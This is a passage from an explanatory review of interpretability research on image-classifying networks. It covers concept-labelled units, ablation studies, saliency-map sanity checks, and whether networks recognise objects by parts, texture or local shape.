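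Fong and Vedaldi also measured IoU on individual photographs. For dogs and for trains, even the best unit had an IoU of 0 on many photographs that contained the object, often because no activation passed the threshold. A unit can miss all of these photographs and still receive its label, because the label is based on IoU over the whole collection.

The weights for a concept form a direction, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the fifth layer, the similarity between "wheel" and "bicycle" was 0.86, so the combination that best marks wheels is close to the one that best marks bicycles. This weakens the case that the layer represents wheels as parts in their own right, since the wheel combination may respond partly to the rest of the bicycle.

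As with the earlier clusters of activations, later layers may not use these combinations. By the third layer, for about 80% of concepts, how well a unit marked the concept alone correlated significantly with how much positive weight it had in the combination. Later work considered both single units and combinations. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) used Network Dissection, Net2Vec and a 16-unit version of Net2Vec as points of comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues defined a unit as anything that gives one number for each input, which includes weighted combinations.

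### Do selective units matter?

Network Dissection and Net2Vec label units but don't show that the network uses them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this by switching units off, and concluded in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

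Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for waterfalls and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

The researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did across all its classes. They then compared this damage with each unit's selectivity; a positive correlation would suggest that more selective units were more important. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so zeroing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers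 showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than other units.

Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made units less selective. They suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network.

A wheel detector might not score highly on this index. Suppose there are ten classes, four of them vehicles, and a wheel unit averages 5 for each vehicle class and 1 for each of the others. Its μ_rest is (3 × 5 + 6 × 1)/9 = 2.33, so its selectivity is 0.36. A unit that averages 5 for one class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.67. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes, and that the results might not apply to units selective for a feature.

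Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. No single unit's removal in the three layers shown lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

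Both sets of results can be true because overall accuracy is an average across classes. If one class out of 365 loses 50 points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. An experiment that measures only overall accuracy will barely detect the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that switching off more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it did more damage to the worst-affected class.

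After any ablation, the worst-affected of the 365 classes will always lose some accuracy, even if only by chance, so the comparison with random directions is important. The researchers rotated the layer, set one of the resulting random combinations of units to zero and rotated it back. The worst class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit.

They also tried to predict which class removing a unit would harm most, using only how well the unit matched each of Broden's concepts. The predictions were right for 38.7% of the units in two networks not used to fit the predictor. Because there were 365 possible classes, this is strong evidence that the concept labels are related to the units' function.

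Bau and colleagues extended the ablations to groups of units in their VGG-16. For ski resorts, the four units that mattered most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers measured accuracy on this class with a balanced test that required telling ski resorts from all other scenes, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
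|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without 20 of its 512 units, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts but did almost as well as before on scenes in general. The researchers chose the 20 units using training photographs and measured the effect on other photographs, so the result isn't just due to picking units that happened to suit the test. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0% across all 365 classes, which is close to guessing.

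*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) measured how independent a unit is from the rest of its layer, and again concluded that interpretable units are not critical for generalisation.

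Only part of the claim by Morcos and colleagues still stands, namely that a network can do well without selective units. The rotation test supports this, as does the finding that batch normalisation made units in the scene-trained AlexNet less specialised but left its accuracy about the same. But when a network has selective units, its performance on particular classes can depend heavily on a few of them.

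The evidence for object parts is thinner, because beds, waterfalls and snow are not parts. Zhou, Sun and colleagues do show one wheel unit in an ImageNet network. Switching it off reduced accuracy most for three classes in which wheels are prominent.

### A car unit and its inputs

Switching off a wheel unit shows that the network needs it to recognise some classes, but not how the next layer uses the unit's response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, to find this out.

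A unit's filter contains a small grid of weights for each unit in the previous layer. Someone who knows what both units respond to can read the grid as showing where the earlier unit's feature should appear relative to the later unit's. Negative weights mark where it should not appear.

In a layer called mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars. Its weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's summary of their article, lists a car-body unit as a third input.

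A simplified version shows why the positions matter. Suppose the window unit has a weight of 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and the wheel unit has the reverse. A car with a window response of 3 at the top and a wheel response of 3 at the bottom gives 6 + 6 = 12. If the car is upside down, the total is −3 − 3 = −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The car unit therefore responds only when the parts are in the right arrangement.

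This is more direct evidence of part-based recognition than a detector count or an ablation, because it shows a later unit combining the responses of part units. But it is only one unit in one network, and this reading of the weights assumes that the "wheel" and "window" units really detect wheels and windows. Olah and colleagues tested their account of some simpler units, which detect curves, by setting all the weights by hand and largely reproducing the original responses. They did not test the car unit as rigorously, and they presented their general claims about such circuits as speculative.

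In the next layer, the network spread its response to cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers had expected another car unit, perhaps a more refined one. They called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves units. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish activations caused by cars from those caused by dogs.

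A polysemantic unit elsewhere in the network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images optimised to activate the unit contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the researchers rejected the idea that these have some subtle feature in common. Network Dissection gives each unit only its best label, so it might label a unit that responds to both dogs and cars as "dog" and not count its response to cars.

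## 2017–2024: does the map change when the network changes?

Switching off a unit tests whether a network depends on it. From 2017, researchers also used interventions to test saliency maps. They changed a network, or how its input was coded, and checked whether the map changed only when the network's behaviour did.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, started with a change that should make no difference. A program can store the same picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. To adapt a network from the first coding to the second, we only need to adjust the constants in its first layer. If m is the shift and w holds a unit's weights, the new constant is

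b₂ = b₁ − w · m

and every activation, gradient and score stays the same.

For the earlier linear score S = 3x₁ + 2x₂ with inputs of 4 and 1, gradient times input gave 12 and 2, a total of 14. If we subtract 1 from each input, the constant becomes 0 − (3 × −1 + 2 × −1) = 5, and the score is still 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 5 = 14. But gradient times input now gives 9 and 0, so the second input gets no credit, even though the picture and the decision haven't changed.

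The comparison used handwritten digits and a fully connected network that was 98.3% accurate under both codings. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two codings, but gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients produced identical maps if the baseline was the lowest pixel value in each coding, but not if it was zero in both. SmoothGrad produced identical maps if the method it averaged did, and not otherwise.

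The failures come from an unintended change in the baseline. A pixel value of zero means blank paper in the first coding and solid ink in the second, so the two maps come from comparing the digit with different images.

A deliberately chosen shift can distort the map more. In the linear example, a shift of (−4, 4) turns the inputs into 0 and 5, so gradient times input gives 0 and 10 for the same score of 14. Kindermans and colleagues calculated a shift that would make a digit's map look like a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. Integrated gradients would have given the original map if the baseline had moved by the same shift, because the difference between image and baseline would have stayed the same.

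### Randomising the weights and the labels

Guided backpropagation passed the shift test easily. It did much worse when researchers kept the picture the same and changed the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map stays the same after training is undone, it can't help anyone find out what the network learned. Their first test works like this:

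1. Compute the map of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. They randomised their main network, Inception v3 (a successor of GoogLeNet), in 17 steps. They used smaller networks for handwritten digits and for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

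The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The researchers trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training pictures. It could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test only on the digits and clothes, not on photographs.

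| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Picture still visible, but signed rank correlation fell to about 0 | Signs changed, but the digit was still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed | Map changed but still covered most of the digit |

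Guided Grad-CAM failed along with guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. Adebayo and colleagues also showed two guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray that people could hardly tell apart, though one came from a network trained to estimate children's ages from their bones and the other from a network of the same design with random weights.

A coding error slightly weakens this table. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reported in *When Explanations Lie* that the code Adebayo and colleagues had used for guided backpropagation wrongly kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. The error may have affected the X-ray example too. After it was corrected, the map still stayed the same when the last layer was random, so the method still failed, but the map depended on some of the network.

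Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with several measures, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern in small windows. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps from Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did. The conclusion that Grad-CAM passed the test therefore depends on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

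### Why integrated gradients gave two answers

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply gradients by the pixel values. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. With a trained network, the last two pixels have gradients of 2 and −3, so the map is (0, 0, 2, −3). With random weights, their gradients might be −1 and 4, so the map is (0, 0, −1, 4). The signed values rank the pixels in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is −1. But many programs draw only the absolute values, (0, 0, 2, 3) and (0, 0, 1, 4), which rank the pixels in the same order, so the correlation is 1. In a large picture, the random signs would average out, leaving a signed correlation near 0.

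Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, made this objection to an earlier version of the study, which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline their attribution is 0 for any network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each, at the same positions, are replaced with zeros.

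When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and new maps dropped to around 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the digits by random numbers gave 0.42, so the remaining correlation came from the digits themselves. When they kept the signs of the maps' values, the correlation fell to 0.

So the numbers from integrated gradients depend on the trained weights, but a picture that hides their signs can conceal this. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that ways of drawing them needed more work. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. It also found that the conclusions about images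 did not transfer directly to text.

### The edge detector

An edge detector is a simple formula that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, with no network or training involved. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps of three photographs, and several of the maps looked very similar to it. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches.

A small calculation shows how an untrained network's saliency map can mark edges. Take a row of six pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and a filter that covers two neighbouring pixels with the arbitrary weights −2 and 1. The filter gives −2 + 1 = −1 on two dark pixels and −10 + 5 = −5 on two bright ones, so the ReLU outputs 0 for both. The result is positive only where dark meets bright, where it is −2 + 5 = 3. If the network's score is the sum of these outputs, its gradient is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0,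 0), so the map marks the edge even though the filter was not trained to find one.

Adebayo and colleagues made the general argument for a single layer of 3 × 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel in such a layer depends only on which nearby positions are active, and this pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge. They suggested that something similar might hold for deeper networks but did not prove it.

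A wheel has a strong circular outline, so a saliency map that traces the image's edges will show a crisp wheel even if the network has learned nothing about wheels. Recognising a part in a map is therefore weak evidence that the network used it. However, a method whose maps resemble an edge detector's output doesn't necessarily ignore the network, since a trained network may rely on edges too.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

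Nie and Zhang explained why guided backpropagation can recover the input picture from a network with random weights. Suppose a patch has one bright and one dark pixel, (1, 0), and the layer has the filters (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first two respond positively to the patch and the other two are inactive. In the backward pass, each active filter adds its weights to the map, multiplied by the signal from the layer above.

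In a random network, those signals are negative as often as positive. If they are 1 and −1, the plain gradient gives (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so the remaining filters are added and never subtracted. When many filters are added, their differences cancel and the total resembles the patch. For example, two filters with positive signals give (2, 1) + (2, −1) = (4, 0). The bright pixel comes out bright and the dark one dark, whichever class we are explaining.

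Small filters make it easy to reproduce the photograph, because a patch of few pixels needs few filters. A random convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a better picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units, where every filter had to cover the whole image. The deconvnet also needs max pooling, because it gets its information about the photograph from the pooling switches.

Training only partly changes the result. Many patches, such as those without edges, do not activate the trained filters in VGG-16, so the map leaves out much of the background. But the choice of class still has little effect on the map. Nie and Zhang altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet hardly did.

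### Why other rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different problem in methods that pass on only positive relevance. These include LRP's αβ-rule with weights of 1 and 0. Suppose every layer has two units, and on the way down each unit gives two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. We start with all the relevance on the first unit to explain "cat", or on the second to explain "dog":

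| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

After five layers the two explanations are the same to two decimal places. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. So the last layers, which determine the predicted class, can change only the overall strength of the map.

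Real networks have a limited number of layers, and convolutions mix relevance more slowly than fully connected layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect. For each of 200 images, they made one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class. On VGG-16, the two maps were almost identical for the affected methods, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The affected methods included LRP's αβ-rule with the usual weights of 2 and −1, but not LRP's basic rule, because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

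DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass. It lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it propagates them back through the network. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the other methods.

Using LRP's basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones helped only partly on VGG-16. Choosing a different class could brighten or dim whole areas of the map, but it couldn't change which details stood out within them.

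People may have overlooked the problem because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object. If that object is a dog, a map that marks the dog for every class looks right. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the earlier theories describe known behaviour but don't predict anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information the network used, rather than a score for each input. This is close to the partial recovery that Nie and Zhang described.

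### Did the choice of pictures decide the result?

The same feature of the photographs underlies an objection to the randomisation tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit is the only thing in its picture. A good map of a trained network should mark the digit, but a map of a random network may well mark it too, in which case the two maps would look alike even if the method was sound.

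They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of what a random network would respond to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each was 99% accurate. They also placed pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the picture from a chosen group of classes. It was about 77% accurate.

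On all these tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks clearly differed. The random network's map covered both the espresso and the baboon, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation. They also warned that the test might be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

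Yona and Greenfeld's examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the trained network, but they don't show that it can explain a choice between classes. They compared trained networks with completely random ones and used a separate network for each task, so the convolutional layers could differ as well as the last layer. Nie and Zhang had already found that trained convolutional layers affect which patches appear. A harder test would be to show one network both objects, compute a map for each class, and see whether the maps differ.

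### What randomising from the top leaves unchanged

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that another kind of test ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. They blurred the 30 regions of a photograph with the highest attributions, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

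Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical maps give 2.01/2.01, or 1. Two unrelated maps of pure noise give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005, which counts as an excellent result in a test that looks for change. Gradient maps are noisy, so they may score well partly for that reason.

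Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same, because top-down randomisation leaves some of the network's behaviour intact:

- If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can. The lake should be dark on the map before and after.
- Networks such as ResNet have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated significantly with their original values.
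- Large activations usually remain influential under random weights. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as large as another group of the same size. When the larger group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the smaller group exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

They concluded that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also admitted that blurring has its own weakness because it produces unnatural pictures.

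The two rankings may conflict less than they seem to. If a photograph has one main object, a map that traces the object's edges will pick out good places to blur, whichever class it is meant to explain. The points about skip connections and large activations don't explain the near-identical maps that Sixt and colleagues found for different classes, because that comparison left the network's weights unchanged.

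### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise through repeated sampling. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing pairs of maps.

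The second version no longer rewards noise. A map of pure noise is as complex before randomisation as after it, so it should show no rise in complexity. But because this version randomises every layer at once, it can't isolate the effect of any one layer. A method that ignored only the last layer could still show a rise, because its map would respond to changes in earlier layers. To find the fault that Sixt and colleagues described, researchers would still need to randomise the last layer alone or compare maps for different classes.

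### What a pass and a failure establish

A failure is informative when the randomisation has changed the network's output. If the last layer is random and the signed map stays the same, the map can't explain why the network chose one class over another. It may still show which patches the lower layers respond to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails.

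Passing a randomisation test establishes much less than failing one. A program that used a network's weights only to seed a random number generator, and then drew noise, would pass the tests that look for change, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map. Its maps would still explain nothing. Sensitivity to what the network learned is therefore necessary for a faithful map, but not sufficient.

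The plain gradient passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, yet it assigned no importance to the wheel in the earlier saturation example, where the wheel supplied all the evidence for a car. Randomising the weights can't reveal that error. Researchers need to know what the network relied on before they look at the map to find it.

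## 2018–2025: parts, texture or local shape

From 2018 onwards, researchers altered the shapes and textures in pictures to see which changes affected a network's answer, and some questioned whether networks recognise objects by their parts at all. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "shape hypothesis" for the usual view that networks build objects out of parts. On the rival account, a network recognises a cat from patches of fur, wherever they are in the picture, without relying on how parts are arranged.

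### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can't use the arrangement of parts, and measured how well it classified images. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, which cover a single position. This limits the receptive field of each unit in the last convolutional layer to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The network, called BagNet, computes class logits from each patch and averages them over all patches.

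The average doesn't depend on where the patches are. Suppose a picture has ten patches, and each patch's logit for "bicycle" is 3 for a wheel, 2 for a frame, 1 for a saddle and 0 for anything else. A bicycle with two wheels, a frame and a saddle scores (3 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.9. A picture with five loose wheels and no bicycle scores higher, at 15/10 = 1.5.

BagNet still did well on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, its top five predictions included the correct class for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as AlexNet, and with 33-pixel patches the figure was 87.6%. Geirhos and colleagues measured 70.0% with 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

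Some of the patches with the highest logits showed parts, such as the beaks of flamingos. Others showed things that often appear with the object, such as fingers against a greenish background for the tench, a fish that anglers hold up for the camera. So a network can use parts to classify an image without representing how those parts fit together.

BagNet's accuracy shows that ImageNet can be solved largely without using the spatial arrangement of image features, but ordinary networks might use it anyway. To test this, Brendel and Bethge masked patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together. If a network only sums evidence from patches, the drops in the logit from masking each patch alone should add up to the drop from masking them all. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks were further from it. VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from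 90.1% to 79.4% on photographs scrambled into textures with similar local statistics. The scrambling method doesn't work for ResNets, so the evidence for patch-summing is strongest for VGG-16.

Heatmaps from the 33-pixel BagNet were also better at finding the pixels that influenced ResNet-50 than two saliency methods that used ResNet-50's own weights. The researchers masked the 100 small squares that each map ranked highest and measured ResNet-50's average probability for its original top class. It was 0.49 with integrated gradients, 0.38 with DeepLIFT and 0.29 with the BagNet heatmaps.

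### Pictures with conflicting shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested texture against shape with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. One image had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then chose a category.

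| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture category. A network whose answers matched the shape in 2 images out of 100 and the texture in 8 would have the same 20% shape share as one whose answers matched the shape in 20 and the texture in 80.

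The preference for texture came partly from the training photographs. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Training a ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs raised its shape share from 22% to 81%. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained and tested on the repainted photographs, placed the correct class in its top five only 10.0% of the time.

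The cue-conflict result is hard to interpret as evidence about parts. Some of the "textures" were crowds of whole objects, such as many bottles side by side, so a network could have chosen the texture's label by detecting bottles or their necks. And a network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still have units that respond to the cat's ears.

### Silhouettes with their parts rearranged

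Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing the arrangement of parts in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and made two altered versions of each. The first had its parts rearranged, which left most of the local contours intact. The second kept the overall shape but had a sawtooth edge.

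| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, correct class in its top five | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People, one second | 28% | 92% |
| People, unlimited time | 37% | 97% |

VGG-19 relied on the local contours and much less on their arrangement, while people showed the opposite pattern. The rearrangement still lowered the probability of the correct class, which was on average 2.26 times higher for the original silhouettes. Six pictures are a small sample, and a sawtooth edge adds new local features (VGG-19 often answered with curly-haired dogs) as well as removing old ones.

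The same study filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object. VGG-19 gave the texture's class a higher probability than the shape's class in 23 of them. It favoured the shape for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Texture had a much smaller advantage than in the cue-conflict images, though VGG-19 seldom gave either class as its top answer.

### Removing one cue at a time

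Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that a forced choice between two cues doesn't show how much a network depends on either. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue when they conflict, yet manage well without it in ordinary photographs. They also found three faults in the cue-conflict experiment:

- The texture pictures brought colours and pieces of outline with them.
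- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthened the signal for texture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) added in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the images are hard to recognise. People's answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

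Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and tested 20 people and 12 networks. Each person saw only one version of a photograph and answered by clicking on a written name. The researchers altered the photographs in four ways:

- For global shape, they cut the photograph into 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled them.
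- For local shape, they shuffled 6 × 6 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to shades of grey.

The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and seven of the networks. ConvNeXtV2, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are newer convolutional designs. ViT is a transformer, and CLIP ViT is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

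| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

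The ResNet-50 with basic training kept four-fifths of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but little more than a quarter when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Training matters as well as design, because the same ResNet-50 handled shuffling far better after modern training, which lasts longer and distorts the training photographs in more ways. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 remained highly sensitive to shuffling despite newer training methods. Some of the ResNet-50's improvement may come from familiarity, since modern training often erases or pastes over blocks of a photograph, which resembles shuffling tiles.

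Shuffling also adds straight edges between the tiles. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the edges from a shuffled photograph onto the intact one. With 8 × 8 tiles, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on intact photographs with the edges added and 0.07 on shuffled ones. The edges could therefore explain about half of the loss at that tile size, but not all of it. With 4 × 4 tiles, the scores were 0.81 and 0.55.

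The comparison between cues is weaker than the comparison between networks because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture also mattered more when the network had to tell all 1,000 ImageNet classes apart. On that task, smoothing the texture left an average of 62% of the original accuracy, while shuffling small tiles left 24%.

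Kim and colleagues found a more even balance between shape and texture using new images that each isolate one cue. The images covered ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. They ranked all of a network's classes by logit and scored the correct one as 1 divided by its rank. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. A figure near one half partly reflects their choice of categories, which they picked to make both cues easy to recognise. Even so, the strong texture bias that researchers found in 2018 seems to depend a lot on how they made their images.

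### Medical and aerial pictures

Burgert and colleagues repeated the alterations with ResNet-50s trained on five collections of medical images and five of aerial and satellite images. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on all the medical collections except the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately for some tissues and only a little for pictures of skin or retinas.

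The networks for aerial and satellite images depended on texture more than those for the other two kinds of picture, and also noticeably on colour. This makes sense because farmland and housing estates look like repeated patterns from above, and a part detector would be of little use in recognising a field. These results fit the earlier evidence that networks learn parts only as far as their task needs them, and they suggest that conclusions from ImageNet may not hold for other kinds of picture.

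### Detecting parts and representing their arrangement

A network that relies on local shape could be using part detectors, since a wheel's rim and spokes are local contours, but it could also be using units that respond only to arcs and corners. The tiles can't distinguish these cases because they are cut without regard to part boundaries. A 37-pixel tile might contain a dog's whole eye or a small piece of a bus wheel.

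The tile results don't rule out patch-summing either. Only about 2% of the 33-pixel squares in a photograph lie entirely inside one of the small tiles, compared with over 40% for the large tiles. Shuffling the small tiles would therefore break up nearly all the patches that a 33-pixel BagNet uses, even though the BagNet ignores how patches are arranged. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the large tiles were shuffled, although they do notice how objects are put together. With only 16 categories, one recognisable piece is often enough to identify the right one.

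Doshi, Konkle and colleagues removed that shortcut in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, guessing succeeds 1 time in 81, or 1.2%.

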